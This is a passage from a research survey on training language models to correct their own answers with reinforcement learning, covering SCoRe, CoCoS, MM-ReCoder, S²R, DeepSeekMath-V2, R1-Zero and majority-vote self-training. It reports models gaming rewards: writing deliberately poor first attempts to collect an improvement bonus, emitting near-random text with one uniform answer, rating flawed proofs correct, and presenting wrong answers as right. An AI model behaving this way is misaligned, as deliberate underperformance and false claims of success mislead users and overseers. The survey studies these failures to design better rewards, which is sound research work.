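The simplest form of on-policy reinforcement learning lets the model make both attempts and gives a reward of 1 if the second is right and 0 if it is wrong. When Kumar and colleagues tried this, the accuracy of both attempts rose, but the difference between them did not, and the model quickly learned not to change its first answer.

Under this reward, the model earns 1 whether it copies a correct first answer or repairs a wrong one. Once it can solve the training problems at the first attempt, copying works as well as any other strategy. Kumar and colleagues point out that only a habit of correcting errors would carry over to new problems, but training with this reward has no way to favour that habit.

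The original model was right 41.4% of the time after revising, but it would have been right 52.6% of the time if it had copied every first answer. It therefore gets more reward by copying until its revised answers are right more often than its first answers.

Successful repairs are also rare. Gemini 1.5 Flash repaired an answer on only 4.6% of the MATH problems, which left few repairs to reinforce. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) identifies this scarcity as the main obstacle for models that work with images as well as text, and adds paired examples to the training to overcome it.

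### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe tries to prevent collapse by training in two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. Stage I maximises the average of

r₂ − β₂ × KL₁

KL₁ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first attempt, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty keeps the first attempt about as good as it was, so a model that always copies its first attempt can't score much above 52.6%. To score higher, it has to write a better second attempt.

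Stage II trains both attempts. It maximises the average of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) − β₁(KL₁ + KL₂)

On MATH, β₁ was 0.01, so the penalty on each attempt was only a tenth of the one on the first attempt in Stage I. (A similarly weak penalty also applied throughout Stage I.) Kumar and colleagues add a bonus for progress, α(r₂ − r₁), to the second attempt's reward. They set α = 10, which gives the four possible outcomes the following rewards.

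| Outcome | First attempt's reward | Bonus | Second attempt's reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rewards would encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose if the first attempt also got credit for the bonus. A wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 in total, while two right answers would earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this by giving each attempt credit only for its own reward, so the first attempt can earn at most 1, and only by being right.

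The best second answer is the same with or without the bonus. r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, and a right answer earns 11 more than a wrong one whether the first attempt was right (1 instead of −10) or wrong (11 instead of 0). Without the bonus, the difference would be 1, so the bonus makes the second answer matter much more relative to the KL penalty. Among the sampled pairs, the bonus also makes a repair earn more than an unchanged right answer (11 instead of 1).

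### What the improvement consists of

The table shows SCoRe's results on MATH and HumanEval, with the correction rate, corruption rate and break-even accuracy calculated from them.

| | MATH, original | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Repaired, share of all | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
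| Spoiled, share of all | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Correction rate, c | 9.7% | 14.5% | 17.1% | 31.9% |
| Corruption rate, γ | 30.0% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| Break-even accuracy | 24% | 86% | 65% | 85% |

The paper's abstract reports that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6%. Before training, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone, since 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in the correction rate, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. If both models had started at 52.6% accuracy, correcting wrong answers more often (the change in c) would have added 2.3 points, and spoiling right answers less often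 (the change in γ) would have added 14.6.

The original model's loss of 11.2 points from revising is also an easy baseline to beat, since a user could keep its first answer. Compared with that first answer, SCoRe raised accuracy from 52.6% to 64.4%. Better first attempts account for 7.4 of these 11.8 points, and revision accounts for the other 4.4. The gain from revision is small but unlikely to be due to chance, as the model corrected 29 wrong answers and made seven correct answers wrong.

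The HumanEval results are better evidence of repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Training did not improve the model's first attempts on HumanEval, but it increased the points gained by revision from 3.0 to 12.2, and about four-fifths of that increase came from more repairs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these figures are based on about 25 programs that revision repaired and five that it broke.

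### Comparisons with simpler training and with voting

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of SCoRe one at a time and tested the results on MATH.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

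Removing any one of Stage I, the bonus, or the on-policy reinforcement learning in Stage II cut the gain from revision roughly in half. Each difference is only about ten problems out of 500, so the results are better evidence for the design as a whole than for how much each part contributes.

The most useful comparison is with the model trained on single attempts, whose first answer was right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's second answer was right 2.6 percentage points more often, but it required generating two answers. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on what else the computation for a second answer could be used for.

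Kumar and colleagues tested this with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. This is some of the best evidence that a trained model can get more from revising than from sampling again. However, like Snell and colleagues, they measured the budget in solutions rather than tokens, which somewhat favours revision. They also didn't test a majority vote by the model trained on single attempts. That model gave better first answers, so its vote might have narrowed the gap.

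### Small models and deliberate failure

SCoRe does not work on every model. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), Cho, Kang and colleagues applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward fell to zero during training. The model hardly revised its programs, and 93% of its wrong second attempts were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two attempts are almost the same, a penalty that keeps training from changing the first also keeps it from changing the second. Cho and colleagues supported this explanation by first fine-tuning the model to make its two attempts differ. The same penalty then no longer caused a collapse.

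Their own method, CoCoS, drops the extra penalty on the first attempt and gives a single reward for the pair:

R = (r₂ − r₁) + 0.5r₁

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that each program passes, so the model earns some reward for fixing even one of three failures. The second term matters because a reward of r₂ − r₁ alone led the model to make its first attempt worse. With r₂ alone, the two attempts became nearly the same again. On MBPP, the trained Qwen model was right 45.0% of the time at first and 54.2% after revision. It corrected 20% of its wrong programs and broke 4% of its correct ones. Some repairs were simple, such as changing a function's name to the one used in the tests.

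*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the first attempt shares in a bonus for improvement. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart from its image. Before the second attempt, the model receives outside feedback, either the chart its code produced or an error message. The table shows how well the drawn elements matched the original, scored out of 100, and how often the model repeated its code.

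| Training | First score | Second score | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts, final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9% |
| Both attempts, with improvement bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then both | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6% |

The bonus added only 0.1 to rewards between 0 and 1, but the model learned to collect it by writing very poor first attempts. Revision then appeared to add 17.6 points, although the final charts scored only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus. A large gain between attempts can therefore be a sign of bad training, so any study that reports one also needs to report the score of the first attempt.

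To keep the model from learning to copy its first attempt, Tang and colleagues have it write one first attempt and eight different revisions of it, and the training program compares the revisions with each other. If the first attempt scores 0.6, a revision that scores 0.75 ranks above a copy, which scores 0.6 again. If every revision had its own first attempt, the revision that scores 0.75 could rank below a copy of a better first attempt that scored 0.9, and the update would reinforce copying. Once the model has learned to revise, a second stage trains the first attempt and the revision together.

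The practical benefit was small. The final version, whose training also used another model's judgments as a reward, scored 83.5 at first and 84.8 after one revision, only 0.5 points above a version trained to write the code once. Part of the gain from revision came from fixing code that would not run. On charts that had already rendered, revision added only 0.3 points on average, less than the 0.85 that GPT-4o gained without this training.

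### Gains that appear in the first answer

Other methods train a model to check and correct itself within a single response. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution until a verification accepted it. They first fine-tuned each model on chains of its own wrong solutions ending in a right one. To keep the model from learning to write the wrong solutions, they trained it only on the verifications and the final solution. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for the last solution of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not. In another version, they rewarded each solution and verification separately.

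For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning on about 3,100 examples, then to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions written by a reasoning model gave 80.2%, so most of the 30-point rise may have little to do with self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost entirely during reinforcement learning. Its average over seven mathematics tests went from 36.6% to 36.7% after fine-tuning, then to 40.3% after reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning led Qwen to correct a larger share of its wrong answers and change a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, which is more direct evidence that it improved revision.

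Ma and colleagues tried two styles of verification. Models asked to verify a solution tended to solve the problem again, and with this style Qwen accepted 91% of its right first answers but caught only 57% of its wrong ones. When trained on examples of checking the answer without solving the problem again, Qwen accepted 83% of its right answers and caught 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers chose the second style because it depended less on the original solution. But the two styles differ little in how much Qwen would gain from answering the flagged questions afresh. That gain depends on the gap between the shares of wrong and right answers rejected, which is 48 points for the first style and 51 for the second.

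*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies the training at an even earlier point. It trains the model to prefer a step that corrects an error in the previous step over the one it would have written if it had left the error alone.

In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on it and revise it, without running any code when it answers. Most of the benefit was a better first answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the original model scored 37.8%, while the trained model scored 52.2% without the prompt that requests reflection and 54.1% with it. Across seven tests, reflection added between 0.2 and 1.9 points.

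Even the small remaining gain isn't clearly due to repair, because Jiang and colleagues compared two prompts instead of the programs before and after reflection. More computation can't explain the gain on the two benchmarks where they counted tokens, since the model used about a third fewer tokens with the reflection prompt. Training the model to revise may still have improved its first answers. On three of the harder benchmarks, it scored an average of 5.2 points higher than a version rewarded only for passing tests.

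### What each method rewards

The table compares the rewards for one revision, assuming a wrong program passes no tests. The ReflexiCoder figures come from applying its published formula and settings, and include 1 point for following the required format.

| Method | Right → right | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Wrong → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S²R, last solution | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
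| SCoRe, second attempt | 1 | −10 | 11 | 0 |
| CoCoS, both attempts | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| ReflexiCoder, whole response | 2.51 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

Jiang and colleagues explain ReflexiCoder's strong first answers by saying that the highest rewards go to responses that are right from the start. But their formula adds a bonus for improvement, so the highest rewards go to responses that start out wrong and are then corrected. CoCoS also adds a bonus for improvement. In both methods, the bonus also counts toward the first attempt's reward, so a model that could reliably fix its errors would get a higher reward by making an error first and then fixing it.

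A right first answer still gets more reward on average than a wrong one as long as repairs often fail. With ReflexiCoder's rewards, a wrong first answer gets 0.75 + 3c on average, which exceeds the 2.51 for a right one only if the correction rate c is above 59%. For CoCoS, the threshold is about 50%, and its Qwen model's correction rate was only 20%. This may be why neither method produced the deliberate failures that Tang and colleagues saw in their task, where a model could easily draw a bad chart and then a good one. Models trained with CoCoS or ReflexiCoder could also start failing deliberately if they became good enough at repair. SCoRe removes this incentive by crediting each attempt separately.

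### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Of the rewards in the table, only the version of S²R that scores each verification depends on whether the model detects that its answer is wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made this part of the reward for a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so the researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

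A verifier can give a bad proof the right score but list faults the proof doesn't have. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's judgment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

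The proof-writing model had the opposite fault. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. (A response in the wrong format earns nothing.) If the written assessment is otherwise sound, the extreme cases earn the following.

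| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed | 1 | 0 |

The model earns more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, but a complete proof always earns more than either. If a proof can only be complete or fundamentally flawed, the model does best by giving itself full marks when it thinks the proof is more likely right than wrong. It does even better by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

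Shao and colleagues tested the trained model on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, they started 32 separate chains of revision, and each chain ran until the model gave its own proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proofs that the model rated highest were also much better than the average.

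These results are encouraging because the model had no outside feedback while revising. But the verifier that graded the proofs had also supplied the training reward, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that verifier. Human experts graded a separate set of results, including a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Those results came from a much larger search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and ran for up to 16 rounds, so they don't show how much revision contributed. Shao and colleagues also didn't compare eight attempts in a chain with using the model's own scores to choose among eight independent proofs.

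### New tasks and more rounds

The gains from training carry over to similar tasks but are usually smaller. Cho and colleagues trained three small models on MBPP and also tested them on HumanEval and ODEX, two other sets of programming problems.

| Gain from revision, in points | MBPP | HumanEval | ODEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.2 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 12.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
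| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.2 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Scores rose in every case, but the gains on HumanEval amount to only four to nine problems per model. SCoRe's 12-point gain on HumanEval after training on MBPP is stronger evidence, although both benchmarks consist of short Python problems.

S²R also tests models on tasks less similar to their training. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 37.9% to 61.6% on a test of logical reasoning and from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that self-correction is a general skill. But the scores measure only final answers, and most of the improvement came from the supervised stage, so the models may simply have learned to reason longer or to answer in the expected form.

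Reinforcement learning also needs some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took models trained with reinforcement learning, showed them wrong solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and asked for corrections in Korean. Models that could not reason well enough in Korean before this training did not learn to correct themselves in it. The smallest ReflexiCoder model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a similar problem. Its reward for improving programs turned negative early in training and stayed negative.

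Most of these methods train only two attempts, and their gains tend to shrink in later rounds. SCoRe's accuracy on MATH rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. Had its rates stayed constant, the many-round formula would have taken accuracy from 60% to about 81% by the tenth attempt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that later answers differ too much from those the model saw in training. The model may also have few errors left that it can repair. MM-ReCoder's average improvement on charts that had already rendered fell from 0.30 points in the first revision to about 0.1 in each of the next two, and was slightly negative in the fourth. CoCoS's accuracy, however, kept rising over the additional rounds that Cho and colleagues tested.

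Training on more rounds might help, but it takes a lot of compute. On-policy training has to generate new conversations for every update, so the compute required grows with the number of attempts per conversation (*DRIFT*, 2026). Kumar et al. and Cho et al. both stopped at two attempts because of limits on their computing infrastructure.

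## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Unlike SCoRe and similar methods, DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero did not reward a successful second attempt, yet DeepSeek reported that the model learned to check and correct its own reasoning. Other researchers have since tested whether this kind of training creates such behaviour or mainly makes existing behaviour more common.

### How correction can spread without its own reward

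DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same question. In the notation of *DeepSeek-R1*, a response with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update then tries to increase the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL

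Here ρᵢ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The clipping removes the benefit of moving ρᵢ more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction. The KL term penalises the updated model for drifting from a reference model.

If one of four sampled responses is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of the right response then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token of the three wrong ones gets −0.58.

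Now suppose all four responses begin with the same words and the same slip, 6 × 7 = 44. Three continue and reach a wrong answer. The fourth adds "Wait, that should be 42" and reaches the right one. The slip gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero. The retraction gets +1.73, while continuing from 44 gets −0.58 each time. The update therefore makes a retraction more likely after this slip, although the reward does not depend on retractions. If the one right response had instead avoided the slip, the update would have made the slip less likely.

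The same process can make a general habit, such as checking, more common. Suppose half of the responses to a question include a check, and 40% of those are right, compared with 20% of the responses without one. Over a large group, responses with a check have an average advantage of +0.22, and the others have −0.22. These averages would be the same if checking had no effect and only appeared more often in responses that were already going well.

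This process has two limits. If a model never retracts anything, the update has no retractions to reinforce. And if the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

### Different traces with the same reward

A reward for the final answer treats very different traces alike.

| What happens in the trace | Final answer | Reward |
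|---|---|---|
| Every step is right the first time | Right | 1 |
| The model makes an error and repairs it | Right | 1 |
| The model doubts a right step and works it out again | Right | 1 |
| The reasoning is wrong but the guess is lucky | Right | 1 |
| The model never notices its error | Wrong | 0 |
| The model admits an error it can't repair | Wrong | 0 |
| The model abandons a right answer | Wrong | 0 |

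*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace that combines real error detection with luck. It comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, which has not yet had reinforcement learning or other training to follow instructions. The model was given an AIME problem in which 900 residents own various combinations of four things, and it had to find how many own all four. It set up a correct equation but made an arithmetic mistake and got a negative number. It then wrote that the number of residents can't be negative, so there must be an error. Its second approach gave 900 = 1924, which it also rejected. Its third gave 73, which is correct.

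The third approach contains two more arithmetic errors. The model got 1,924 instead of 2,024 when it added the four ownership figures, and 805 instead of 905 for 437 + 2 × 234. Both results are too low by 100, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other. The model twice noticed that something was wrong but never found the mistake. Yue and colleagues present the trace as correct reasoning, and training on final answers would reinforce all of it.

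### The claims for o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Outside researchers cannot easily check OpenAI's claim that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, because OpenAI did not release the weights of o1 or its base model. They have instead tested the idea on DeepSeek's models and smaller open ones.

R1-Zero is the clearest case because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers skipped fine-tuning on human solutions partly because such solutions often leave out reflection and checking. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions. R1-Zero's accuracy rose to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, or 86.7% with a majority vote, and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH problems. DeepSeek-R1, the later model, scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as o1's 79.2%, but its training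 also included written examples of reasoning.

DeepSeek uses "aha moment" both for the trace in which R1-Zero restarted its work on nested square roots and for a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes DeepSeek's claim more broadly, as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text. That needs more evidence, because a model can start using a word more often without gaining a new ability.

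The timing of the rise in "wait" is also hard to interpret. R1-Zero hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length jumped. DeepSeek sees the rise as a stage in the model's development, but the higher limit may have contributed to it.

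### Reflection in base models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in models that had not had this training, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave the models 500 MATH questions and sampled eight responses to each at a range of temperatures. They counted a response as self-reflection only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and GPT-4o-mini also judged that the model was reflecting. Each test made mistakes on its own. For example, one response contained "check again" only as an instruction to test the next number in a list.

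Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula. In another response it wrote "Aha!" when it reached a useful identity, but it did not correct anything. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning increased reflection but did not introduce it.

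It probably came from the pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a large amount of mathematical reasoning and web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic data on purpose.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection was associated with higher accuracy. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared accuracy with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate, which is roughly what one would expect if reflection made no difference. But a model may reflect mainly when a solution is going badly, so reflection could help and still be associated with lower accuracy. A better test would remove or insert the reflection at the same point in a trace.

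### Longer responses and better scores

Liu and colleagues point out that the training formula can cause some of the growth in response length that researchers often treat as a sign that a model is learning to reflect. The usual version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong response of 1,000. This penalises long wrong answers too lightly. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same.

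This bias can't fully explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. It favours short right answers, yet on the 500 MATH questions, right and wrong responses grew by a similar proportion. Wrong responses went from about 1,000 characters in the base model to 8,200 in R1-Zero, and right ones from about 620 to 5,000. The bias may not have affected R1-Zero at all, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

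The growth in length does weaken the evidence from word counts. DeepSeek tracked how often the model used ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", and found a five- to sevenfold rise during training. If these counts are per response, responses eight times as long would produce at least as large a rise even if the model reflected no more often per page. The rise in "wait" is more informative because the model hardly used the word at first.

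A poor starting prompt can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt template and 0% with DeepSeek's. After reinforcement learning, their version scored 51.4%. That is a gain of 25 points over the Qwen template but only 13 over the bare question, so some of the apparent learning is the model adapting to the prompt template.

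### Starting habits and the effect of training

If reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model already has, models with different habits should benefit differently. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

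In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained for 250 steps with PPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results and backtracked from failed approaches much more often than Llama did.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to show particular habits.

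| Preparation of Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Examples with backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large gains, up to Qwen's level or above |
| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with right solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of similar length | About 30–35% |

The placeholder result rules out longer responses as the explanation, and the result with wrong solutions shows that Llama did not need examples with correct answers. When the examples included all the habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while the model gradually stopped setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

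Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama further on less specialised data, 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that another model had rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen when this text was rich in the four habits, but improved little when the text contained few of them.

This is strong evidence that a model's starting habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that the habits are necessary, since Llama had only 250 steps, with four responses per question, to discover them. Countdown also suits these habits unusually well. A missed target is easier to recognise than a mistake in a long argument, and backtracking means trying another combination.

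Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one expression after another until it found a solution. Someone counting reflective phrases would conclude that the model was checking less, although it was still testing its attempts.

### One attempt compared with many

Yue and colleagues asked whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They compared the models' coverage, which is the share of problems solved at least once, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They used models trained by several groups, including those from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), and trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. The table shows results for their own GRPO run, tested on 821 competition problems outside the training set.

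| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled accuracy on a single attempt but reduced coverage. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss in coverage. From step 150 to step 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so the later training mostly improved performance on problems the model had already seen.

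The other models followed the same pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the 2024 AIME, a base Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model did not solve.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and found the same pattern on the other 18. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution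 to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Such readings can miss errors, as the problem about the residents shows. But guessing can't explain the programming results, because those answers had to pass tests.

Coverage falls partly because the trained model's answers are less varied. Raising its temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's recovered only some of the lost coverage. But fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised coverage above the base model's at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can add new patterns of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made existing ones more likely.

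### New abilities or more reliable ones

The line between creating an ability and making an existing one more likely can be unclear. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so it will almost never succeed in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time. In a test like Yue's, this would look like a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

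Yue and colleagues found few such cases, but their training runs were short. In 450 steps, their model learned from about 460,000 responses, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. When they sampled 32 responses per question instead of 8 during training, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They leave open whether larger runs could change the result. Their findings cover only open models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters.

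*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its title, that training on a planned sequence of problems (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its base. The GRPO formula suggests one reason the order could matter. If the model never solves a problem, every response gets a reward of zero, and the model can't learn from that problem. If training on easier problems first raises the model's success rate on the individual steps, it may start to get some right answers on the harder problem and can then learn from it.

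Training can make self-correction more useful by making an existing habit more frequent. If a model used to recover from an error once in 50 attempts and now does so in half of them, a user who asks for one answer benefits. But none of these experiments measures whether recovery becomes more frequent. Coverage and single-attempt accuracy both count right answers, regardless of whether the model corrected an error along the way.

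### Training on the model's own majority vote

If training mostly makes existing answers more likely, a model may be able to improve without being told which answers are right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question 32 times and rewarded the responses that agreed with the majority.

This worked well at first. Trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, the model did about as well on three new competition sets as a model trained with the true answers. At best, its accuracy was roughly double the base model's. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it kept pace with ordinary reinforcement learning for the first 400 to 600 steps. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward suddenly rose.

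The model had learned to earn the reward more easily by writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. When all 32 responses agree, they all match the majority and get the full reward, whether or not they are right. Because every response then gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and the reward stops changing the model. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

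Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay this.

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which could be as little as 1% of the data.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, which gave similar accuracy and more stable training.
- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, which prevented the collapse for three passes through the data and did about as well as training on all of DAPO with true answers.

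The researchers could also pick out the easy problems without true answers, by choosing those on which the model agreed with itself most often.

Even without a collapse, this reward can work against self-correction, because it penalises repairs of errors that most of a model's responses share. Suppose the right answer to a question is $24, and four responses give $24, $18, $18 and $9. The majority answer is $18, so under the GRPO formula both responses with $18 get an advantage of +1 and the right one gets −1. If the right response started with the common error and then repaired it, the update makes that repair less likely. Majority votes can still help a model give its usual answer more reliably.

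### Admitting a failure without repairing it

A model may recognise that its answer is wrong without being able to fix it. Admitting this would help the user, but a reward based only on the final answer gives an admitted failure the same score as a false claim of success. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects such admissions, which they call failure disclosure. Disclosure is separate from self-correction, since a model can admit a failure and leave the answer wrong, or fix an error without mentioning it.

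Two small models were first fine-tuned to report failures on Countdown. Each model was then trained with GRPO in 20 runs of 300 steps, which differed only in the random seed and rewarded only success at the task. A third model, Qwen2.5-32B, was not fine-tuned to report failures but was instructed to do so in its prompt.

| Model | Training runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
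| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

For the two small models, runs that did almost equally well at the task differed greatly in how often they admitted failure. Reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce admissions. Qwen2.5-1.5B admitted 68% of its failures before this training and 63% on average afterwards, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. When it did not admit failure, the model either stopped without comment or presented a wrong answer as right. It made these false claims in 9% to 28% of its failures, depending on the run. The 32-billion-parameter model's results are harder to interpret because its success at the task also varied widely.

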